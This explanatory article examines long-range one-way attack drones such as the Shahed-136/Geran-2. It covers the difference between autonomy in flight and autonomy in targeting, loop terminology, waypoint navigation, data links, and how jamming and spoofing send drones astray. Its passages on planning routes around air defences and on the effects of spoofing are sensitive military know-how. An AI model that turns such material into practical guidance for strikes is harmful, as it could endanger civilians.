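# Preprogrammed Routes and Adaptive Targeting in Long-Range One-Way Attack Drones

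## What are one-way attack drones, and what makes a weapon autonomous?

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. The best-known example is the Shahed-136, designed by the Iranian company Shahed Aviation Industries. Russia first bought it, then began to build it under the name Geran-2. It is a propeller aircraft with triangular wings, 3.3 to 3.5 metres long and 2.5 to 3 metres across, weighing about 200 kilograms. *Shahed-131 and 136* (2026), a data page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a speed of about 180 kilometres per hour, a payload of 20 to 50 kilograms and a unit cost of $20,000 to $50,000. Range estimates run from 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres, the highest from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Some later Russian versions carry a 90-kilogram warhead but have a smaller fuel tank and a much shorter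 range, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal's visual guide *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs*. Russia received its first shipment in mid-August 2022. *From Shahed to Geran* (Bondar and Errera, 2026) dates the first publicly documented use in Ukraine to 13 September, when Ukrainian forces recovered wreckage near Kupiansk.

The American counterpart is LUCAS (Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), which its makers reverse-engineered from the Shahed-136. US forces first used it in combat in Operation Epic Fury in 2026. Ukraine's long-range one-way attack drones, including the An-196 Liutyi and the FP-1, do the same job with different airframes.

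### Drones, loitering munitions and cruise missiles

In its basic form, a one-way attack drone has no sensor for finding a target and no link to an operator. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to reach coordinates stored before launch, so it can hit only stationary targets. A loitering munition can wait over an area until a target appears. It usually carries a camera, transmits video and receives commands, so it can also attack moving targets such as vehicles. *Networking the Shahed* (Hinz, 2026) separates the two classes on this basis. Most loitering munitions depend on a direct radio path to a ground station, which limits their range to several tens of kilometres without a relay, while a drone that needs no link can fly hundreds or thousands of kilometres.

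That account fits most but not all loitering munitions. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines the class more broadly, as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensors to hover over, detect and crash into targets. This definition includes the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar signals and needs no video.

Cruise missiles differ from long-range drones mainly in degree. *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones*, a primer from the newsletter Missile Matters, describes cruise missiles as faster, with heavier payloads and better guidance, often including a seeker for the last part of the flight. A seeker lets a cruise missile hit a moving ship as well as a fixed building. Some cruise missiles can accept a new target in flight and others cannot, so a data link does not separate the two classes. A drone becomes more like a cruise missile when it is given a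 jet engine, a seeker and a bigger warhead, as some Russian variants have been. The primer classifies two Ukrainian jet-powered weapons, the Palianytsia and the Peklo, as missiles, although Ukrainian commentators call them "missile-drones".

Writers often mix these labels. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iran's Shahed Drones* (2026) calls the Shahed-136 a one-way attack drone and a loitering munition in the same sentence. A guest commentary from RUSI, the London defence institute, also calls it a loitering munition and notes that many people use "one-way attack drone" as a synonym. OSMP files the Shahed-136 under guided missiles, because it is a powered munition that can change course after launch, and adds a "drone" tag so readers can find it.

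These weapons are confused with each other partly because they all end their flight in the same way. Their ancestry probably adds to the confusion. According to CSIS, the Shahed line began as a copy of the Harpy with satellite navigation added, so a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates descends from one that searches for targets. The drones also keep changing. Hinz calls "loitering munition" a mischaracterisation, which is right for the basic model, but some Geran-2s have carried a camera and a data link since mid-2025, and the label is no longer wrong for those. OSMP's statement that the drones cannot be remotely piloted also holds only for the basic model, so a drone's name is a poor guide to how it reached its target.

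### Autonomy in flying and autonomy in targeting

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define autonomy in its simplest form as the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input. They add that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, drives itself through traffic, but a passenger still picks the destination.

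A basic Geran-2 flying 1,000 kilometres at 180 kilometres per hour is in the air for about five and a half hours, and nobody steers it during that time. It flies almost entirely autonomously but has no autonomy in targeting, because a person chose the coordinates and the drone will dive on them whether there is a power station or an empty field there.

Bode and Watts, drawing on research at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also separate mobility from targeting. Mobility covers the functions a system uses to direct its own motion, such as flying through waypoints, the stored positions that make up a route. Targeting covers searching for a category of object, identifying it and striking it. Identifying an object means establishing what it is, selecting it means choosing it as the thing to strike, and engaging it means using force against it.

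The terms "select" and "engage" are not used uniformly. *Warfare* (2026), an entry in a reference work, treats a radar's detection of an object as "selection" and the judgement about whether the object is a proper target as part of "engagement". Two people can therefore agree that a weapon "selects and engages" targets but disagree about which step contains the decision that matters.

Homing is hard to classify because a drone that follows a truck and steers itself into it can look as if it chose the target, even when a person did. Bode and Watts classify homing as mobility when an operator has chosen the target, since the drone then only follows it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, similarly argue that a machine that tracks a target a human has identified raises far fewer problems than one that finds a target and hands it to a human to track. They recommend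 describing a weapon's autonomy separately for each function, since scholars and governments have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

A common alternative is to rank weapons on one scale from manual to fully autonomous. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that autonomy is generally accepted to be a spectrum, but that there is no accepted benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz doubt that one spectrum is enough, because a machine's relationship to its operator, its complexity and the kind of decision it performs can vary independently. For example, a landmine is a very simple device, yet nobody intervenes between the footstep and the explosion. They also note that published "levels of autonomy" matched so poorly that the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, dropped the idea in 2012.

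### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public argument uses other terms, which describe a human's relation to "the loop". Scharre and Horowitz give the usual meanings. With a human *in* the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person before continuing. With a human *on* the loop, it continues by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human *out* of the loop, it continues and nobody can intervene.

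The phrase "in the loop" doesn't specify when a person decides or what they know at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, applies it to weapons that engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, including "fire and forget" missiles, which complete the attack without further human input. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition, quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), covers robots that deliver force only on a human command. The phrase applies whether the person gives that command after ten minutes of study or after a glance at a blurred picture.

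*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the whole metaphor, explains that "on the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to. The term does not specify whether the person has the time or information to intervene, and the line between it and "in the loop" is unclear. Bode and Watts, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, place a person who approves targets that the machine has found *on* the loop, but they also report that manufacturers advertise loitering munitions with this approval step as having a human *in* the loop. Sources also disagree about "semi-autonomous", which means "on the loop" in *Warfare* and "in the loop" in the Congressional Research Service's briefing.

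"Out of the loop" conflates two different things, that nobody can stop the weapon and that nobody chose the target. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop rather than on the loop, even though a commander can switch it off, because it selects and engages targets once active and no person could keep pace with it.

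Nobody can intervene after a basic Geran-2 is launched, so on Scharre and Horowitz's wording the human is out of the loop. But a person selected the target, so on the Congressional Research Service's wording the human is in the loop. The apparent contradiction arises because the phrase "in the loop" doesn't specify a task. The human is out of the loop for flying the drone but in it for selecting the target.

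Wilson and colleagues trace some of the trouble to the metaphor of being "in the loop". Someone who is "kept in the loop" at work receives information and normally does nothing with it, whereas in a control loop information goes one way and instructions come back. An operator who receives pictures from a drone but cannot send it a command is in the loop only in the first sense. DiNapoli concludes that the concept helped with simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones. For these drones, at least, describing who chooses what, and when, is more informative.

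### Five arrangements and two measures

Long-range drones and their relatives can work in five ways. The ordering below is made for explanation and is no official scale.

1. The target and the route are both fixed before launch. This is the basic Shahed-136.
2. The target is fixed, but the route can change in flight, for instance to avoid bad weather or an air defence site. The change may come from a person or from software.
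3. A person changes or picks the target in flight. The operator may send new coordinates, or may look at video from the drone and choose something in the picture.
4. A person picks an object and the drone follows it to impact alone.
5. The drone picks an object that fits a target profile, a stored description such as the signal of a certain type of radar.

Two Israeli weapons illustrate the boundaries between the later arrangements. The Harop's operator sends it to a holding area, watches its video feed and selects a target. The munition then tracks the target and dives, though the manufacturer says the operator can still abort and attack again. The Harop therefore combines arrangement 3 with the automatic tracking of arrangement 4. If the operator could not abort after tracking began, the last part of the flight would fully match arrangement 4.

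The Harpy belongs to arrangement 5. Its user designates an area and a set of radar frequencies, and the munition searches the area for a matching signal and homes in on it. Within those limits, which radar it attacks depends on which one transmits. The Harpy can stay airborne for nine hours, and if the radar goes silent, it can break off and resume its search. This description is based on the published design. Bode and Watts could not verify when, or whether, anyone has operated the Harpy in that mode.

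A single flight can involve several control arrangements. A drone might follow a stored route for three hours, receive a new target from an operator and then lock on to it for the last kilometre. Assessing a strike therefore requires knowing which arrangement was in force when the choice of target became final. Two useful measures for comparing arrangements are how late the last human decision about the target comes and how specifically that decision describes the target.

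| Arrangement | When the last human decision about the target comes | What that decision describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed target, fixed route | Before launch, often hours before impact | One place, by its coordinates |
| 2. Fixed target, changeable route | Before launch, as in arrangement 1 | The same one place |
| 3. Person changes or picks the target | During flight, for as long as the link holds | A new place, or an object the operator can see |
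| 4. Person picks, drone follows | At the moment of lock-on | One object the operator has seen |
| 5. Drone picks by target profile | Before launch, or when a person starts the search | A type of object within an area |

Both measures need careful interpretation. Coordinates can specify a place to within a few metres without indicating what will be there when the drone arrives. A target profile describes a kind of object, perhaps in great technical detail, but doesn't specify which one to strike or exactly where it is. A late decision can still be a bad one if the picture is poor or the operator has four seconds to look at it.

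Still, the measures show differences that a single scale from "simple" to "autonomous" would hide. Arrangement 2 may use a lot of clever software, but it is the same as arrangement 1 on both measures. Arrangement 5 does not have to use the newest technology, since the Harpy dates from the 1980s and 1990s. Arrangement 3 can give people more control over a strike than arrangement 1, although it needs far more equipment.

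Suppose a planner stores the coordinates of a warehouse at eight in the evening because army trucks are parked beside it. When the drone arrives at half past one, the trucks have left and a civilian repair crew is working in the yard. In arrangement 1, the drone attacks anyway, because nobody can revise the decision made five and a half hours earlier. In arrangement 3, an operator can see the crew and send the drone elsewhere. This requires a camera, a modem and antennas, which Hinz prices in the thousands of dollars, and may require other aircraft to relay the signal. Scharre and Horowitz note that a more sophisticated machine does not necessarily take over more tasks from people, and in this example the added equipment lets a person change the target after launch.

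However, an operator who transmits new coordinates without any picture of the target decides later than the planner did but may know no more about it. If the link drops before the drone reaches the yard, the strike may still go ahead as the planner decided. Control also doesn't guarantee restraint, because an operator who can spare the repair crew can also choose to attack the trucks or the crew.

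## How does a drone follow a preprogrammed route to a fixed target?

In arrangement 1, people do nearly all of their work before take-off. One of the fullest public accounts of that work is from CNN (2024), which spent two days in September 2024 with a long-range drone unit of Ukraine's military intelligence agency as it prepared to attack an ammunition depot at Kotluban, in southern Russia. The Ukrainians said that railway wagons inside the depot held newly delivered Iranian missiles, but Iran denied having sent any.

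### From coordinates to the dive

The unit's commanders started with a map showing the target and the reach of Russian air defence and electronic warfare systems. They agreed that the drones should arrive at about 3 a.m. and set the intervals between launches. The unit's commander then gave his men a USB key with the mission data, and they prepared routes with more than 1,000 waypoints for each of the unit's 12 or so drones. Other crews across Ukraine readied about 90 more aircraft. About 30 per cent of the whole force flew as decoys to draw Russian fire. The planned flights were 450 to 550 miles long (roughly 720 to 890 kilometres).

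Pilots controlled the take-off from a car that chased the drone down the runway. After that the drone flew by itself, and the crew followed its progress on trackers.

Other forces load their plans in much the same way. OSMP describes Shaheds as flying along manually entered coordinates. According to Alma Center's *Debris of Intercepted UAVs*, an Israeli analysis of wreckage, the crew of a related Iranian-type drone enters the flight path and point of impact by computer before launch. For shorter Ukrainian strikes, 30 to 180 kilometres behind the front, FBC News describes a soldier with a laptop who gave each drone its target before the crew loaded it onto a slingshot launcher.

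The drone carries a list of positions called waypoints, often with altitudes, and the last entry is the target. Many times a second, the autopilot estimates the drone's position, compares it with the planned one, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. If a side wind pushes the drone 200 metres to the right of the line between two waypoints, the autopilot turns it slightly left until the gap closes. When the drone comes close enough to a waypoint, the autopilot takes the next one from the list, and at the end of the list it puts the drone into its final dive.

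All of this depends on the position estimate. A satellite receiver calculates the drone's position from the signals of GPS or its Russian equivalent, GLONASS. An inertial measurement unit senses the drone's acceleration and rotation, which the autopilot can use to calculate how far and in which direction the drone has moved since its last known position. That calculation needs no outside signal, but its small errors add up. A constant heading error of one degree puts an aircraft about 1.7 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres, and about 17 kilometres off after 1,000. The first Geran-2s combined the two methods, which, according to CSIS, kept the drone from straying too far from its route when the satellite signal failed.

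Later drones have other navigation aids. Ukrainian sources cited in *Networking the Shahed* think that the Geran-2 can also estimate its position from mobile-phone masts. Some one-way attack drones navigate partly by camera, comparing the ground below with stored images to work out their position rather than to find a target.

The dive has become steeper. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia has changed drone attack tactics against Ukraine to bypass air defense* reports that in May 2025 Yurii Ihnat, Ukraine's Air Force spokesperson, described drones that flew at altitudes above 2 kilometres and then swooped directly onto the target. Viktor Taran, who heads a Ukrainian training centre for drone operators, says newer variants dive at angles of up to 60 degrees. A steep dive leaves defenders less time to react, but the drone still flies to the same stored point.

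### What a drone without a target sensor cannot detect

Every step in the autopilot's cycle concerns the drone's own position. The basic Geran-2 has no target sensor, so it cannot detect whether the target is still there, what it is, or who is nearby.

At Kotluban the missiles were reportedly in railway wagons, which a locomotive could have pulled out that evening, so the planners had to trust that their intelligence would still be correct at 3 a.m. To learn what the drones had hit, the unit had to check human sources on the ground, Russian Telegram channels and satellite images, and only then did it count a mission as a success. The first satellite images of Kotluban showed mostly scorched fields. CNN confirmed a direct hit only through an image from its own sources.

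Old intelligence is less of a problem when the target is fixed infrastructure, because the coordinates of a substation, for example, stay valid for years. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, found that from late 2022 Russia sent Shaheds against smaller parts of the Ukrainian power grid, such as substations, and kept cruise missiles for the major power plants.

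Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries rely on the same fact but target specific equipment. Before each mission, engineers tell the drone operators which components a refinery cannot run without, according to Meduza's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. Ukrainian forces then hit the same equipment again before workers can finish repairing it. Planning such a strike takes a good deal of industrial knowledge, but a drone in arrangement 1 carries only the resulting coordinates.

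The missing sensor also makes it hard to explain a strike afterwards. On 30 January 2025, a Shahed hit a residential building in the city of Sumy and killed at least nine people, according to OSMP. The damage alone can't show whether a planner chose that building, relied on bad information or chose another target that the drone missed. *Remote killers*, a 2022 investigation by The Insider with Bellingcat and Der Spiegel, listed the same possibilities for Russian cruise missiles that had struck civilian sites: the missiles left their programmed path, the intelligence was unreliable, or the destruction of civilians was the purpose. Because a weapon can work as designed whether it follows bad intelligence or a criminal order, investigators need the plan itself, or testimony about it, to determine which it followed.

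### Planning a route around air defences

A propeller drone that flies at 180 kilometres per hour is too slow to outrun most threats, so its survival depends heavily on its route. Planners need to know where the radars, guns, missile batteries and jammers are, how far each can reach and how recently someone confirmed its position. If a mobile battery moves within reach of the route after planning is finished, a drone that only follows its preprogrammed route will fly into the battery's range.

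The shortest line to a target may cross the densest defences. A detour reduces the time within their reach, but an extra 150 kilometres takes 50 minutes at that speed and requires more fuel, which leaves less space for the warhead. It also gives observers longer to report the drone, and the information about the target is older when the drone arrives. How large a detour is worth making depends on how much the planners trust their map of the defences.

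Altitude involves a similar trade-off. Ground-based radar has trouble detecting very low aircraft, and a gun crew northwest of Kyiv said in the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more deadly* that it had five or six seconds to find and destroy a low-flying Shahed. Higher up, the drone is easier to see but harder to hit with a machine gun. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence says the drones moved over time from flying below 1 kilometre to flying at 2 to 3 kilometres, where its mobile fire teams struggled. Ukraine has since responded with interceptor drones that can climb to several kilometres.

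Russian routes were once easy to predict. Oleksiy, the commander of the gun crew near Kyiv, recalled that Shaheds bound for the capital often followed the Dnipro River or the Odesa highway and were simple to destroy. By the spring of 2025 this had changed. The Ukrainian outlet Texty traced Kyiv-bound drones that entered through the Sumy, Kharkiv, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* reports that their corridors were 60 to 70 kilometres wide, too broad for the available helicopters to cover.

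Ihnat likewise said that Russia kept changing the drones' routes. He may have meant new routes for each attack or many turns within one flight, and neither requires a new capability in the drone. People on the ground who see a Shahed turn cannot tell whether a planner programmed the turn before launch.

To plan better routes, Russia needs to know where the defences are, and the drones help it find them. A radar must transmit to detect an aircraft, and the transmission reveals the radar's position. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe Gerans as pathfinders that force radars to transmit and so help Russia plan later routes, and Taran reports the same use. Drones may also send back their position, speed and altitude. *Networking the Shahed* describes this as likely because planners could use the data to see where drones disappear and improve the next routes.

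Most of this adaptation therefore happens in a planning office between attacks, and it isn't necessarily fast. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found that pulses of Russian strikes are typically 4 to 8 days apart. They suggest that Russia has not become quicker at producing plans, but that each plan now supports a longer surge.

#### Ukraine's routes into Russia

Ukraine loses the largest share of its long-range drones at the front line, where Russian air defence and electronic warfare are densest, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Reaching Moscow* (2026). Its forces try to avoid these defences, but also destroy them. In Russia's Bryansk region, a team of six destroyed about 20 small surveillance radars over several months. The radars had formed a continuous network for detecting low-flying aircraft, and their loss opened a corridor for drones flying further into Russia. A fighter from the centre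 that ran the operation strongly implied that strikes on St Petersburg and the Ust-Luga oil terminal would not have happened without it. This is the centre's assessment of its own work, though a gap in low-altitude radar cover would plainly help.

Ukraine also has foreign help planning its routes. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence helped Ukraine decide on routes, altitudes and timing, and that the United States was closely involved in all stages of planning. The Irish Times' *US intelligence helps Ukraine target Russian energy infrastructure, report says* (2025) relays the account, which cited three people familiar with the operation. An unnamed US official said Ukraine selected the targets and Washington then supplied intelligence on their vulnerabilities. Kryzhnyi's *US helping Ukraine bypass Russian air defences* (2026) summarises a second Financial Times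 report of American help with routes, published in July 2026 and citing senior Ukrainian officials. Later that month the Financial Times reported that France had also helped.

The sources are anonymous, but they come from both the American and Ukrainian sides and agree about the routes. They are less clear about the targets. According to Meduza's summary of the July reporting, the intelligence helped Ukrainian commanders understand exactly "where to hit". Ukraine may well pick the refinery while foreign analysts help to pick the spot inside it. People make both of these targeting decisions before launch.

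Kryzhnyi reports at least 194 strikes on Russian refineries in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in the same period of 2025. Analysts attribute the increase partly to higher drone production and better management, so it is hard to tell how much the intelligence and better routes contributed.

### Manoeuvres that leave the target unchanged

In arrangement 2, the drone can leave its stored path, but its target stays the same. Ukrainian reports of this go back to at least spring 2025, when Oleksiy said that some Shaheds started to manoeuvre when his crew turned a searchlight on them. He thought this could be new programming in the drone's visual guidance.

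In the summer of 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist also called "Flash", reported complex manoeuvres that he believed were aimed at interceptor drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia once again finds way to evade Ukraine's smartest defenses*. On 30 April 2026, he said that Shaheds manoeuvred when interceptors approached. He also published a photograph of a camera that might be responsible, according to NV's *Moscow upgrades its attack drones with evasive maneuver capabilities* (2026) and Ukrinform's *Shahed drones begin maneuvering when interceptor drones approach*.

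Automatic detection would explain what Beskrestnov saw, but so would an operator who watches a video feed and sends commands, or a series of turns that planners stored in the route. The April report makes stored turns less likely, because a planner cannot know when an interceptor will arrive. It does not show whether a person or software reacted to the interceptor.

The evidence from the cameras is also inconclusive. Militarnyi's *New Cameras and Antennas Found on Downed Shaheds* describes rear-facing cameras and extra antennas for transmitting video, so someone probably watches the video. The outlet suggested that Russia might be testing evasive manoeuvres or using the drones to scout the routes of Ukrainian interceptors. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026) describes the cameras as a way for operators to watch for interceptors approaching from behind.

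The evidence is better for Russian reconnaissance drones. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Have Begun to Serially Equip Supercam Drones With Interceptor Evasion Systems*, reports from October 2024 described ZALA drones with radio detectors for automatic evasion. In March 2025, observers noticed that reconnaissance drones carried an additional camera, which used machine vision to detect interceptors and trigger an automatic response. Russia therefore seems to have the technology, and its use on the Geran is plausible. But most reporting on Shaheds goes back to Beskrestnov, a single well-informed observer on one side of the war.

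None of these explanations affects the choice of target. After the turn, the autopilot again calculates how far the drone is from its route and steers it back. A rear camera can detect an aircraft behind the drone but doesn't show what is ahead. Even if the camera used the same kind of image recognition that could pick out a truck on a road, the drone would still dive on the coordinates a person had stored.

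In May 2025 112.ua, a weak source, quoted Beskrestnov as saying that Shaheds could circle and select alternative targets if electronic warfare protected the main one. If correct, this would go beyond arrangement 2, but the report gave no technical evidence. The simplest way to produce this behaviour would be to store a second set of coordinates and a rule for when to use them.

Software would then determine which of two places the drone strikes. Strictly, this would be a small case of adaptive targeting, because the target changes after launch. But a person would have picked both places beforehand, and the switch would depend on interference with the drone's navigation, not on anything it had sensed about either target. It would be closer to a preprogrammed route with two possible endpoints than to the Harpy's search for a radar.

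### When jamming moves the point of impact

Satellite signals are weak when they reach the ground, and both sides interfere with them. Jamming covers the signal with noise, so the receiver can't calculate its position and the drone must rely on inertial navigation, whose error grows over time. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, which makes the receiver calculate the wrong position.

Suppose a false signal shifts a drone's calculated position 5 kilometres east of where it really is. The autopilot, working correctly from the false position, steers west to correct a nonexistent error, and the drone then flies parallel to its route, 5 kilometres to the west. If the false signal lasts, the drone will dive 5 kilometres west of its target.

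False GPS signals change a drone's estimate of its own position but not its stored target. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, told Euronews (2024) that Ukraine was feeding Shaheds "false GPS targets", which gives a fair idea of the effect.

Available figures give only a rough idea of how often this happens. On one night in early December 2024, Russia launched 110 drones and decoys. Ukraine shot down 52 and listed 50 as "lost", meaning that they were not shot down and did not reach their targets. In early 2026, a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks, according to CSIS. Neither figure is a count of armed drones sent astray. The Kyiv Independent reports that about half of the drones arriving over Ukraine are dummies without warheads, and that many of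 these are recorded as lost.

#### Stray drones in the Baltic states and Finland

Some of the best-documented stray drones are Ukrainian ones that came down in NATO countries in spring 2026, during attacks on oil facilities in northwestern Russia. The table draws on Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026), OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026), and the Associated Press report *NATO jet shoots down what's believed to be a Ukrainian drone*, published in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

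| Date in 2026 | Where | What happened | Probable destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Near Lake Lavysas, Lithuania | A drone crashed | The Russian oil terminal at Primorsk |
| 25 March | Auvere, Estonia | A drone hit a power plant chimney | Possibly the Russian port of Ust-Luga |
| 25 March | Krāslava district, Latvia | A drone crashed | Possibly Ust-Luga |
| 29 March | Southeastern Finland | Two drones came down | Not reported |
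| 7 May | Rēzekne, Latvia | A drone hit an empty oil storage tank | Targets in Russia, according to Ukraine's foreign minister |
| 19 May | Southern Estonia | A Romanian F-16 shot down a drone | Targets in Russia, according to Estonia's defence minister |

Ukraine apologised to Finland in March and apologised again after the drone was shot down in Estonia. Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister resigned after the strike at Rēzekne. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, points out that only a small share of the hundreds of drones launched towards northwestern Russia have strayed, and blames Russian jamming and spoofing.

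That explanation is well supported in general but hard to prove for any single drone. The Estonian military reported heavy Russian jamming and spoofing during the flight of 19 May. But Estonian investigators who examined the remains of a drone that had exploded in their country could not establish its exact route, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication. They concluded that it was probably Ukrainian and found no sign that anyone had aimed it at Estonia.

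A stray drone hit an oil tank at Rēzekne, but this is weak evidence that software on board recognised the tank. Such recognition is possible in principle, and Ukraine does send drones against oil facilities, but this is only one match, and other strays came down near a lake and in open country. Ukraine's foreign minister attributed the incident to Russian electronic warfare.

#### A navigation error or a machine's choice?

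A drone that has lost its way can kill people in a place that nobody on the launching side chose, but the drone did not choose that place either. Choosing a target requires responding to something about the target, and a misled Geran-2 responds only to its estimated position. If a drone without a target sensor hits a chimney, it would have flown the same path had there been an empty field there instead. A drone that searches for trucks, by contrast, flies on and keeps looking if the truck is missing.

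This makes the strike a navigation error. The computer steered the drone to a place that no person chose, but that doesn't mean the computer chose it. A gust of wind can also carry an artillery shell onto a house that no one targeted.

Sometimes people other than those who launched a drone may have chosen where it went. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian systems had deliberately diverted the drones that entered Latvia. If Russian operators used spoofing to steer a drone towards a particular place, they made that choice. An adviser at the Estonian defence ministry left the matter open, saying that the drones "either strayed off course or were diverted", as quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia's propaganda* (2026).

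*Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, December 2026) reports that Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, said drones diverted over the city now strike wherever they happen to be. The drones may be following a stored instruction to dive when they can't reach their coordinates, but an operator with a radio link could also make them dive.

A stored instruction of this kind would still not be target selection, or make the drone's targeting more autonomous, because it would respond to a navigation failure and not to what was below. But "error" would be too mild a word, because someone would have decided in advance that a drone lost over a city should explode there. The people behind the drone would therefore bear more of the blame.

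A strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may have worked differently. A much smaller Russian drone, a Molniya, exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage attributed the deaths to an experimental onboard system that chooses targets, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. If they are right, data from the drone's sensor helped determine where it struck.

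Such a strike is no different for the victims from one by a spoofed Geran-2, but the two should be classified differently. If navigation errors counted as machine choices, every rocket with a faulty gyroscope would be an autonomous weapon. Treating recognition software's mistakes as navigation errors would exclude the cases at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons. The remedies also differ, since an antenna that resists spoofing can keep a Geran-2 on its route but can't stop software from mistaking a civilian car for a military one.

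Calling a strike a navigation error doesn't excuse it. A force that sends hundreds of drones towards a heavily jammed city can expect some of them to hit places nobody chose, and its planners are legally required to take that into account.

### A cruise missile with fixed coordinates

Russia plans its cruise missile strikes similarly to the Ukrainian unit that attacked Kotluban. The Insider and its partners identified about 30 military engineers at the Main Computation Centre of Russia's armed forces, who worked in three teams, each handling one type of missile. Computers calculate a route from maps, terrain models and descriptions of the target. Armed couriers then usually carry the route to the launching unit on a secure storage device such as a USB drive.

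A member of the centre told Bellingcat that planners must simulate the complete flight path from launch site to target, according to The Moscow Times' *Investigation Names Russians Coordinating Deadly Ukraine Strikes* (2022). They then load the path and an algorithm that adjusts the course in response to various inputs. Like the drone's autopilot, this algorithm corrects the flight towards a target that people have already chosen.

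The missile has more equipment for the task. A Kh-101 can carry a 450-kilogram warhead, compared with 90 kilograms for the most heavily armed Gerans. Russian cruise missiles use sensors in flight to compare landmarks below with the planned course, and The Insider describes a final phase that includes target recognition. In this phase, the missile corrects its aim by comparing what its sensor detects with a stored description of the specific target the planners chose, rather than searching an area for anything that fits a general type.

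A cruise missile can therefore sense far more about its target than a basic Geran-2, but it is no more able to select what to strike. For both weapons, people make the last decision about the target before launch, and they choose one specific place. If flying for hours without a pilot made the basic Geran-2 an autonomous weapon, a cruise missile with fixed coordinates would be one too.

One-way attack drones and cruise missiles are also likely to become more alike. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans expect Russia to turn the Geran into a cheap cruise missile, even if that means building fewer, because simple drones get through defences too rarely to be of much use in a short war with NATO. A faster Geran that was more likely to reach its target would still belong to arrangement 1 as long as its target could not change after launch.

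## What changes when a person can redirect the drone in flight?

A data link between a drone and its operators can carry position reports, short commands or live video. Each gives the operators a different amount of control over the strike.

### What the link carries

Position reports go from the drone to the people who launched it. They need very little bandwidth, since a position, speed and altitude fit in a text message. They can help with planning later routes, but they don't let anyone control the attack under way.

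Commands sent to the drone are short. New coordinates take a few dozen characters, and an order to call off the attack takes fewer. A link that carries these commands lets operators change the target during the flight, which puts the drone in arrangement 3. If the drone has no camera, though, its operators must learn about the target from some other source. In the earlier warehouse example, planners who hear at one o'clock that the army trucks have left can divert the drone, but they will know about the civilian repair crew only if someone is watching the yard.

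At sea, a second drone may watch the target ship. OCIMF's *Loitering Munitions* (2023), a briefing from an oil companies' shipping association, reports that witnesses sometimes heard another drone near a ship under attack, possibly one sending live pictures to a command centre. Coordinates still go out of date quickly. A ship making 12 knots moves about 370 metres in a minute, and OCIMF expected operators to lose contact once the attacking drone began its final steep dive. Updated coordinates could bring a drone close to a moving ship, but hitting it would also require a good prediction of the ship's course or a sensor on the drone.

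Live video needs the most capacity, and the operator's commands must return with little delay. But it lets the operator search an area, pick a target the planners didn't know about, and keep checking it almost until impact. How well this works depends on the delay. If the drone responds to the operator two seconds after an event in front of its camera, a Geran-2 flying at 180 kilometres per hour will have travelled 100 metres, and a jet-powered version at 500 nearly 280. A train is an easier target than a car under these conditions because it is long and can't leave its rails.

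An operator can also use live video just to steer the drone by hand to a target that planners had already picked, such as a substation. Evidence of live control is therefore not always evidence that the operator changed the target in flight.

### From a satellite SIM card to live video

The earliest firm evidence of a communications link is a SIM card for Iridium, a satellite phone network. Fabian Hinz's *Networking the Shahed* reports that a Shahed-series drone used in at least one attack on merchant shipping in 2023 carried the card. Iridium satellites pass data to one another, so a drone needs no ground station nearby. Hinz infers from the network's low capacity that the link probably carried position data, new tasks or updated target locations. The card shows that the drone could communicate, but not that anyone changed its target.

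In November 2023, Ukrainians recovered a Geran with a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. The modem held a SIM card from the Ukrainian operator Kyivstar. According to the telecoms news site Commsrisk (2023), some commentators guessed that Russia wanted to send the drone new commands. The analysts cited in CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* thought the modem was meant to report the drone's position. Several months later, another drone reportedly had a modem paired with a video camera. By June 2025, almost all Gerans carried a standard module with two modems and both Russian and Ukrainian SIM cards.

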